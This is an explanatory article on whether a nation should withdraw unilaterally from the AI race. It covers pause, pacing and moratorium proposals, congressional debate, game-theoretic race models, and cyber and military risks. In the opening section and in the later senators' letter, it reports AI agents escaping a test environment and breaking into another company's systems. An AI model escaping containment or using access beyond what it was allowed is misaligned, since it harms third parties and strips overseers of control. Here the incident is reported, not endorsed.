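# Unilateral withdrawal from the AI race: the security and commercial arguments against it, and the replies

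## What would it mean for a nation to withdraw from the AI race?

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The main competitors are a few American and Chinese companies, backed by governments that expect AI to decide much of the future balance of military and economic power. A nation would withdraw by stopping or deliberately slowing its own development of such systems. The usual argument against withdrawal is that rivals would keep going, so the nation that withdrew would lose security, income and influence, and the world would get the same technology anyway.

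People who want to stop or slow down mostly fear the technology more than the rival. Their chief worry is loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Some people who build these systems share this worry. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the American company OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that no company had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in response.

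### The competitors, the goal and the inputs

The leading American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. All of them want to train or match frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and refers to AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task.

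Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that all three depend on talent. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models, and it is the input that governments can most easily count and block. Algorithms are much harder to hold back. Josh Lospinoso, head of the defence technology company Shift5, told the same hearing that they end up in academic papers and doctoral theses, so guarding them only delays their spread.

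The US and Chinese governments both take part in the race. Matheny told the senators that China's national strategy is to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. A Fudan University analysis of the May 2026 US–China summit cites a Reuters report from that month that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

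### What would stop and what would carry on

"Withdrawal" covers at least five different policies, and they differ a lot in what a nation gives up.

A nation could end frontier development for good. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to this in September 2026, when he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Such a ban would still leave existing models and specialised tools in use, and how much frontier work it ended would depend on what lawmakers prohibited. It would also get harder to enforce over time. In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten), a survey of a 2023 debate among AI risk specialists, Scott Alexander pointed out that better chips and training methods keep lowering the computing power that a given model needs, so regulators who start by controlling supercomputers might eventually have to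 control laptops.

A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable. People and businesses could keep using existing models, and companies could keep making them more reliable. Safety research could continue too, but on older models, which Alexander considers a real drawback because alignment researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones. Chip makers would keep improving their products. When the pause ended, companies could use several years' worth of better hardware at once, and capabilities might jump instead of climbing gradually, a problem specialists call compute overhang.

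Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Training, sales and research continue, but new models arrive later than they otherwise would. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

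Delaying releases is a much weaker step. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI held back the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised similar concerns. Such a delay loses a company customers but need not reduce its capability, since its engineers can keep training the next model and use the unreleased one themselves.

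The last policy is to halt data centre construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing centres could keep running, and the bill doesn't limit what companies train in them. It would therefore cap the growth of American compute without restricting algorithms, data or talent. Frontier models would probably keep improving for a while, but more slowly.

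### Alone, on condition, or together

Any of these steps can be unilateral or mutual. In unilateral restraint, a nation stops or slows its own AI development without a matching step by its rivals. In mutual restraint, two or more rivals each stop or slow on condition that the others do the same.

Under conditional restraint, a party offers to stop if its rivals stop, and carries on until they agree. Two heads of leading companies have taken roughly this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Both remarks appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Such an offer requires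 little sacrifice from the party making it, because nothing stops until the rival accepts.

"Conditional" has a second meaning in this debate, in which a pause depends on danger rather than on what rivals do. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which its proponents describe in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would start a pause once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. That pause would still be mutual, since the plan is a treaty. By contrast, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, which, read literally, committed it to pause even if its rivals did not. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted that pledge back to the company in an August 2026 letter.

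Whether a pause is unilateral also depends on who the parties are. If every American company paused together, the pause would be mutual among the companies but unilateral for the United States. Much of the argument since 2023 comes from people confusing these two levels.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 bill

The public debate took its present shape with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

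The letter formally proposed mutual restraint, but nearly all the key actors in early 2023 were American companies, and it set out no plan for including China. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This answer supports a short unilateral pause but not a long one.

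Four weeks after the letter, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told a hearing of a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". This has been the dominant reply ever since. Rounds expected AI to be the determining factor in all future competition between great powers. He asked the witnesses whether they expected other countries to pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and the others did not.

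Matheny said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker and that it was unclear how the United States would use the time. He wanted democracies to keep the lead and set the norms. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data analytics company with large defence contracts, asked what would be different after five months and 29 days, apart from the advantage given to the adversary. He worried more about standards than weapons, because China required its generative models to display socialist characteristics and such models might become the world's default. Lospinoso expected adversaries to keep developing AI and the United States to fall behind in cybersecurity and military applications.

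The witnesses conflated two claims. Rounds argued that stopping alone is harmful, and Matheny argued that stopping together is infeasible. The case against any pause needs both claims, and someone who accepts the first but rejects the second should favour negotiating a joint pause. Matheny also said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to secure their models against theft. If a rival advances partly by stealing, a nation that races ahead with poor security helps that rival advance.

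No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The institute's next large campaign dropped the time limit. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. One signatory described the statement in Asia Times as a call for a global ban. But in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), another signatory,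 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The one-sentence statement names no country and no means of enforcement, so it leaves open whether one nation should adopt the prohibition before others do.

The data centre bill is much more specific, and of the main proposals it comes closest to unilateral withdrawal, because neither the start nor the end of its moratorium would depend on what other countries did. The moratorium would begin on the day of enactment. It would end only when Congress had expressly lifted it and had passed laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share AI's wealth with the public and shield households from higher electricity bills.

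To address international rivalry, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, which its sponsors say would stop a global race. The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips more than those that make their own, and Alexander had warned in 2023 that Chinese chips would eventually be good enough. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece, dismissed the plan as unilateral disarmament that would let other countries surpass American companies. The bill has little support in Congress so far. The House version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

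### Few advocates ask a nation to stop alone

Most people who campaign for a pause reject the unilateral version as firmly as their opponents do. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published in Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause by itself. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter protests, and quotes three advocates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none is disadvantaged, not for one country to stop research and fall behind. The activist group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional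 pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

The most detailed plans have the same structure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using current, safe applications.

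Some campaigners do support a unilateral pause. PauseAI (2024) wrote in its policy proposal that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States, because it is home to nearly all the leading companies. But it conceded that no country can be expected to keep this up for long if others do not join. A few campaigners think that even a lone American pause would make the world safer, since rivals would have less American research to imitate. Few people propose a unilateral pause, though, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was mostly answering a minority view when he said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress).

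The objection still matters because mutual restraint usually starts with one party acting alone. Somebody has to halt a training run or open a data centre to inspectors first, and until the others follow, that party is exposed to everything Rounds described. A nation is exposed in the same way if an agreement fails. Alexander's supporter admits that China might sign and then secretly defect, leaving the United States pausing alone without knowing it. How much a nation should risk for a treaty therefore depends on how bad it would be to be the only one keeping it.

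Domestic regulation raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A testing requirement or a licence slows the companies under one government's authority but not their foreign competitors. In an August 2026 letter, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), a group of US senators complained that the administration's unpredictable limits on access to American models were pushing customers toward Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yet the same senators wrote that the government could not stay passive after the OpenAI escape. Similarly, in 2023 Matheny recommended a licensing regime for large AI models, which would have bound American developers whether or not China adopted one, minutes before he called a verifiable pause close to impossible.

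## Why might each side keep racing when both would prefer to stop?

Two governments can agree that stopping together would be better than racing, and each can still conclude that it should race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning is usually behind the claim that a nation would lose too much by stopping alone, and it holds even if neither government is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

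### The payoff table

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once whether to stop developing frontier models or continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* before rejecting it. To present that case, they assign the following values to the four outcomes, where higher is better.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
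| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each state would most like to continue while the other stops, because it might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Its second choice is for both to stop, which spares them the dangers of a race. Its third is for both to continue, since both then face those dangers and neither gets ahead. The worst outcome for a state is to stop alone, because it gives up its position and could still be harmed by an AI system that escaped its developers' control in the other state.

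If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 2 by continuing. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had stopped.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If A alone stopped, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Stopping together is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. A promise to stop therefore achieves nothing by itself, because if A believed B's promise, A would expect 4 from continuing. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

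Politicians tend to use only half of this argument. When Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't, he was relying on the right-hand column, where B continues. Good evidence that China would pause would answer his argument but not the full dilemma, in which the United States has a reason to continue even if China is certain to pause.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same idea into a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses while its rival advances becomes less secure, and since safety work slows capability growth, both countries cut it to the minimum. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it favors racing by construction. The paper justifies this on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate risk while misaligned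 AI is a prospective one. That is a claim about how governments weigh the two dangers, and a government that expected the dangers of AI to arrive just as soon would have no reason to weigh them that way.

Governments reasoned this way long before anyone wrote down a payoff table. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but Britain would be no worse off than before. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

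### Why fear is enough to start a race

In the table, each state has two reasons to keep racing: the hope of getting ahead, which is worth 4 instead of 3, and the fear of being left behind with 0 instead of 2. If each state would rather stop together than win alone, the hope disappears and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side stops if it trusts the other to stop. Jervis, a political scientist, explained why such states may race anyway.

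His explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies. Other states had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. A state cannot remove such fears by declaring peaceful aims, because it cannot bind its future leaders to them.

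Misunderstanding makes the dilemma worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive often assumes its rivals know this too, so when they arm in response, it takes this as proof of aggression. Jervis cites a Senate exchange about the treaty that founded NATO, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning an attack had any cause to fear the alliance. An American official who regards American AI as a safeguard for democracy could make the same mistake about a Chinese effort to catch up.

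How much a state fears falling behind depends on how badly it would suffer if others exploited its restraint. Jervis considers this the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought it had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead. Supporters replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

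It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. States must then react fast to any build-up, because a war could be over before they had caught up. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's extra spending with a smaller amount of its own, and the race tends to die down. If states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by buying only defensive ones, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it builds. Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart, and he thought Europe before 1914 came close to it.

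Defensive work on AI seems hard to distinguish from offensive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools that find software vulnerabilities help defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. Work on defence may therefore speed up offence. Frontier models in general also have both uses, so a rival government cannot tell from a more capable American model what the United States plans to do with it.

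Whether AI favours attackers is much less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list the main worries: AI might help someone invent biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that other states rely on for nuclear deterrence, or run an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attacks on the nuclear deterrent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults, which favours defence. But Ukraine is evidence about today's battlefield technology, and probably not much about superintelligence.

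Even a mistaken belief in the benefits of moving first can keep each side racing. In 1914 the European powers thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they hurried to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI, because they can't count it as they count planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect states to reach different conclusions about how AI changes the balance of power. A government that is unsure where it stands may well speed up just in case.

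### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

In the payoff table the two states are identical, and each can only stop or continue. Real competitors also choose how many precautions to take, and some are ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first formal treatment of the race to the bottom on AI safety.

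Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

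A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability, *e* the enmity between the teams and *s* the leader's safety.

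1. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the laggard can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the laggard must make up the capability gap by taking fewer precautions. Its safety has to be just below *s* − *d*, and that is also roughly the payoff it can expect.
3. The laggard accepts defeat as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
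4. The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leader can be careful if it is far ahead or if the teams don't much mind losing to each other.

Suppose enmity is 0.8. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. The leader doesn't choose a higher safety level because the laggard would then have a reason to overtake it. At a lead of 0.4, the laggard can expect 0.1 if it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.2) and about the same if it cuts its own safety far enough to win, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2 and expect nearly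 0.2, compared with 0.12 for staying behind.

Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. The more capable team would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.5, while the laggard would get 0.2 instead of 0.1. But the laggard could then win and triple its payoff by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, so the arrangement fails for the same reason as joint stopping in the payoff table.

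Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the leader alone commits to full safety, but their payoffs imply an answer. With a lead of 0.4, the laggard would choose a safety level just under 0.6 and win. The leader's payoff would drop from 0.5 to about 0.12. The chance of disaster would fall from 50 to about 40 per cent, because the laggard needs to give up less safety to beat a careful rival than a hurried one. With a lead of 0.6, however, the chance of disaster would rise from 25 to about 60 per cent, because a laggard that far behind has to abandon most of its precautions to win. In this model, then, a leader with a substantial lead loses much of its payoff by being careful alone, and the risk to everyone else may rise or fall.

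### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. The second case can arise because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8, where the maximum capability measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

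| What teams know | Two teams, maximum capability 0.8 | Five teams, maximum capability 0.8 | Two teams, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 70% | 84% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 35% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

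More surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. It removes the fear of an unseen rival, but it also lets two evenly matched teams see how close they are, which is when they take the most risk.

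Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed an important assumption of the original model, that the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, they gave the lower-scoring state some chance of winning too. They used a number called decisiveness to measure how strongly a small advantage affects the odds. When decisiveness is extremely high, luck disappears and their model gives the same answer as the original. In their model, the laggard's safety equals the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.4, the laggard's safety is 0.1.

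Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, since there is little point in cutting corners if luck will probably decide the outcome. The older warning that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous holds only in very decisive races. In their main numerical example, decisiveness must be above about 6, and below that private knowledge is more dangerous. So whether the United States and China should reveal how advanced their models are depends partly on how predictable AI progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI may fit that description, because companies have improved it for years by adding data and compute to methods they already know.

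The older model also assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests be dangerous too, the race got riskier. Each state then captures less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. The researchers also considered rivals that differ in how much they mind a disaster. If autocracies mind less, as the researchers suggest, a democracy will take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

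Their historical examples fit the model fairly well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made this race worse, whereas public knowledge intensified the satellite race. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority until the public launch of Sputnik showed how close the contest was. Both cases were picked to illustrate the theory, so they show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how common they are.

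An earlier model suggests that a big lead isn't always safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and co-authors found that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, reassuringly finds that under moderate hostility the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

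### What changes when the game is more realistic

In the payoff table, each country is a single player. Roussel and colleagues argue that two players are enough because so few countries have the compute and talent for superintelligence. That is a reasonable way to count countries, but it leaves out what happens inside them. The US government doesn't directly choose how fast OpenAI or Google works, and a company may have its own reasons to race even if Washington would rather stop.

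The table also assumes that both governments know the payoffs and rank them in the same order. If they thought a disaster likely enough, racing would no longer be the dominant strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the thresholds for a game with two fixed strategies, always safe and always unsafe. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and safe development is the only equilibrium above about 92 per cent. Between those thresholds, both are equilibria. The percentages depend on that game's payoffs and are not estimates of the actual risk from AI, but they show that treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma involves an assumption about what governments believe.

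In the table, neither side can check whether the other has stopped. Inspections could make that possible and improve the prospects for an agreement, but they would not guarantee one. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), monitoring can sustain a joint pause for a while, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium too.

The most important assumption may be that each side chooses only once. Jervis noted that defecting is the only rational choice in a single prisoner's dilemma, but not in one that repeats indefinitely. Suppose that A and B choose again every year, and that each will stop racing for as long as the other does but will race forever once the other resumes. A state that resumes gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every year after that (2 instead of 3). If it values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's, it gains nothing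 overall by resuming, so stopping together becomes an equilibrium.

How well the threat of retaliation deters cheating depends on how quickly each side would notice it. If a state could cheat for two years before its rival found out, the threat would deter it only if it valued each year at least about 71 per cent as much as the one before. Deterrence also depends on there being a future in which to retaliate. A government that thinks one breakthrough could give it a decisive strategic advantage next year has little reason to fear punishment afterwards, so its situation is again close to a game played only once. Jervis recommended splitting large agreements into small steps, so that each side risks little at any point and can see whether the other has kept its word.

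In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined a more realistic version in which two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader moves ahead of safety research by a margin it chooses, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. So a self-interested leader may stop for a time even while its rival keeps racing.

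Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model generously assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In the model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that abandons pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

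## What security would a nation risk by stopping alone?

In the payoff table, a state that stops alone gets 0, which could represent anything from a few more stolen files to conquest. A lag in AI could plausibly harm a nation in five ways. Rivals might break into its computers more easily, fight more effectively, read more of its secrets, or threaten to cut off AI models it depends on. A small lead might also compound until the leader could dominate everyone else. Some of these harms could follow from a lag of weeks, while others would probably take years.

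Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for keeping a lead over China. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that democracies rather than the Chinese Communist Party shape the rules for the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the tighter chip controls it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

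The National Institute for Public Policy, an American national security think tank, published a blunter version of this argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, contend that a great power needs its own cutting-edge AI, and that the United States must move as quickly as possible to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance". This means having better military technology than its adversaries and being able to outmatch them at each step as a conflict escalates.

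If a nation stopped frontier development, its armed forces could still use existing models to find software flaws, analyse intelligence and steer drones. They could also adapt those models to new tasks and buy more of the weapons that use them. The nation would give up only the abilities of later models, so how much security it lost would depend on the gap between its best existing model and the best that its rivals built afterwards. The leading country would still be ahead on the day it stopped and would fall behind only later.

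### Cyber attack and defence

In cyber security, even a lag of a few months could do harm. If attackers are the first to get a model that finds flaws older models miss, they can exploit those flaws until defenders find and patch them.

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

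A wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 might seem to confirm this fear. The clearest figures come from Japan, where businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about five times September's daily rate. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that there were fewer than 200 cases a month in the spring and that many of the new attacks relied on AI tools. An attack on one cloud provider disabled services for 495 companies and public bodies, and a frozen food distributor had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*.

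On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure.

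But a lag at the frontier doesn't explain most of this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also saw a rise from September, found that attackers were using free tools such as Artex and Cairn to try weak passwords and other long-neglected weaknesses much faster than before, rather than exploiting new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They combined these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* explains. Experts told The Straits Times that most of the attackers in Japan and South Korea wanted money, and one saw no evidence of direct state involvement.

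State hackers seem to use much the same tools. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that US officials suspect hackers affiliated with China of using Artex to breach an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. No US agency has publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own. A Chinese state-sponsored group used an American system, Anthropic's Claude Code, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Dodge and Hochberg count about four successful intrusions.

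American companies led the world in frontier models throughout this period, but attackers still got in. A nation that paused could still fix its passwords and use existing models to search its own systems for weaknesses. But it would be exposed to flaws that only a rival's newer model could find. The NCSC expects AI mostly to scale up familiar tactics, but Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* notes that AI had just helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70 per cent of websites. So the danger Anthropic describes is real, even if it probably caused little of the damage in autumn 2026.

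### Military planning, targeting and autonomous weapons

AI can help an army find targets, plan operations and coordinate drones faster than its opponent, which may then lose forces before it can respond. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects that a government could field a newly capable model "in weeks, not years".

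James Fearon expects much longer delays. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Even if an AI system had brilliant ideas about how to make drone swarms work, he writes, somebody would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of further decisions before they could use the new weapon. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, assumes that major militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

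Both views are probably right about different things, since better software for drones that an army already owns could spread about as fast as any other update, whereas a new kind of drone needs a factory. A lag of a few months would therefore matter most if a war broke out during it and the enemy already had plenty of suitable hardware. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific early on. But those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he thinks the United States could protect them much better with current technology.

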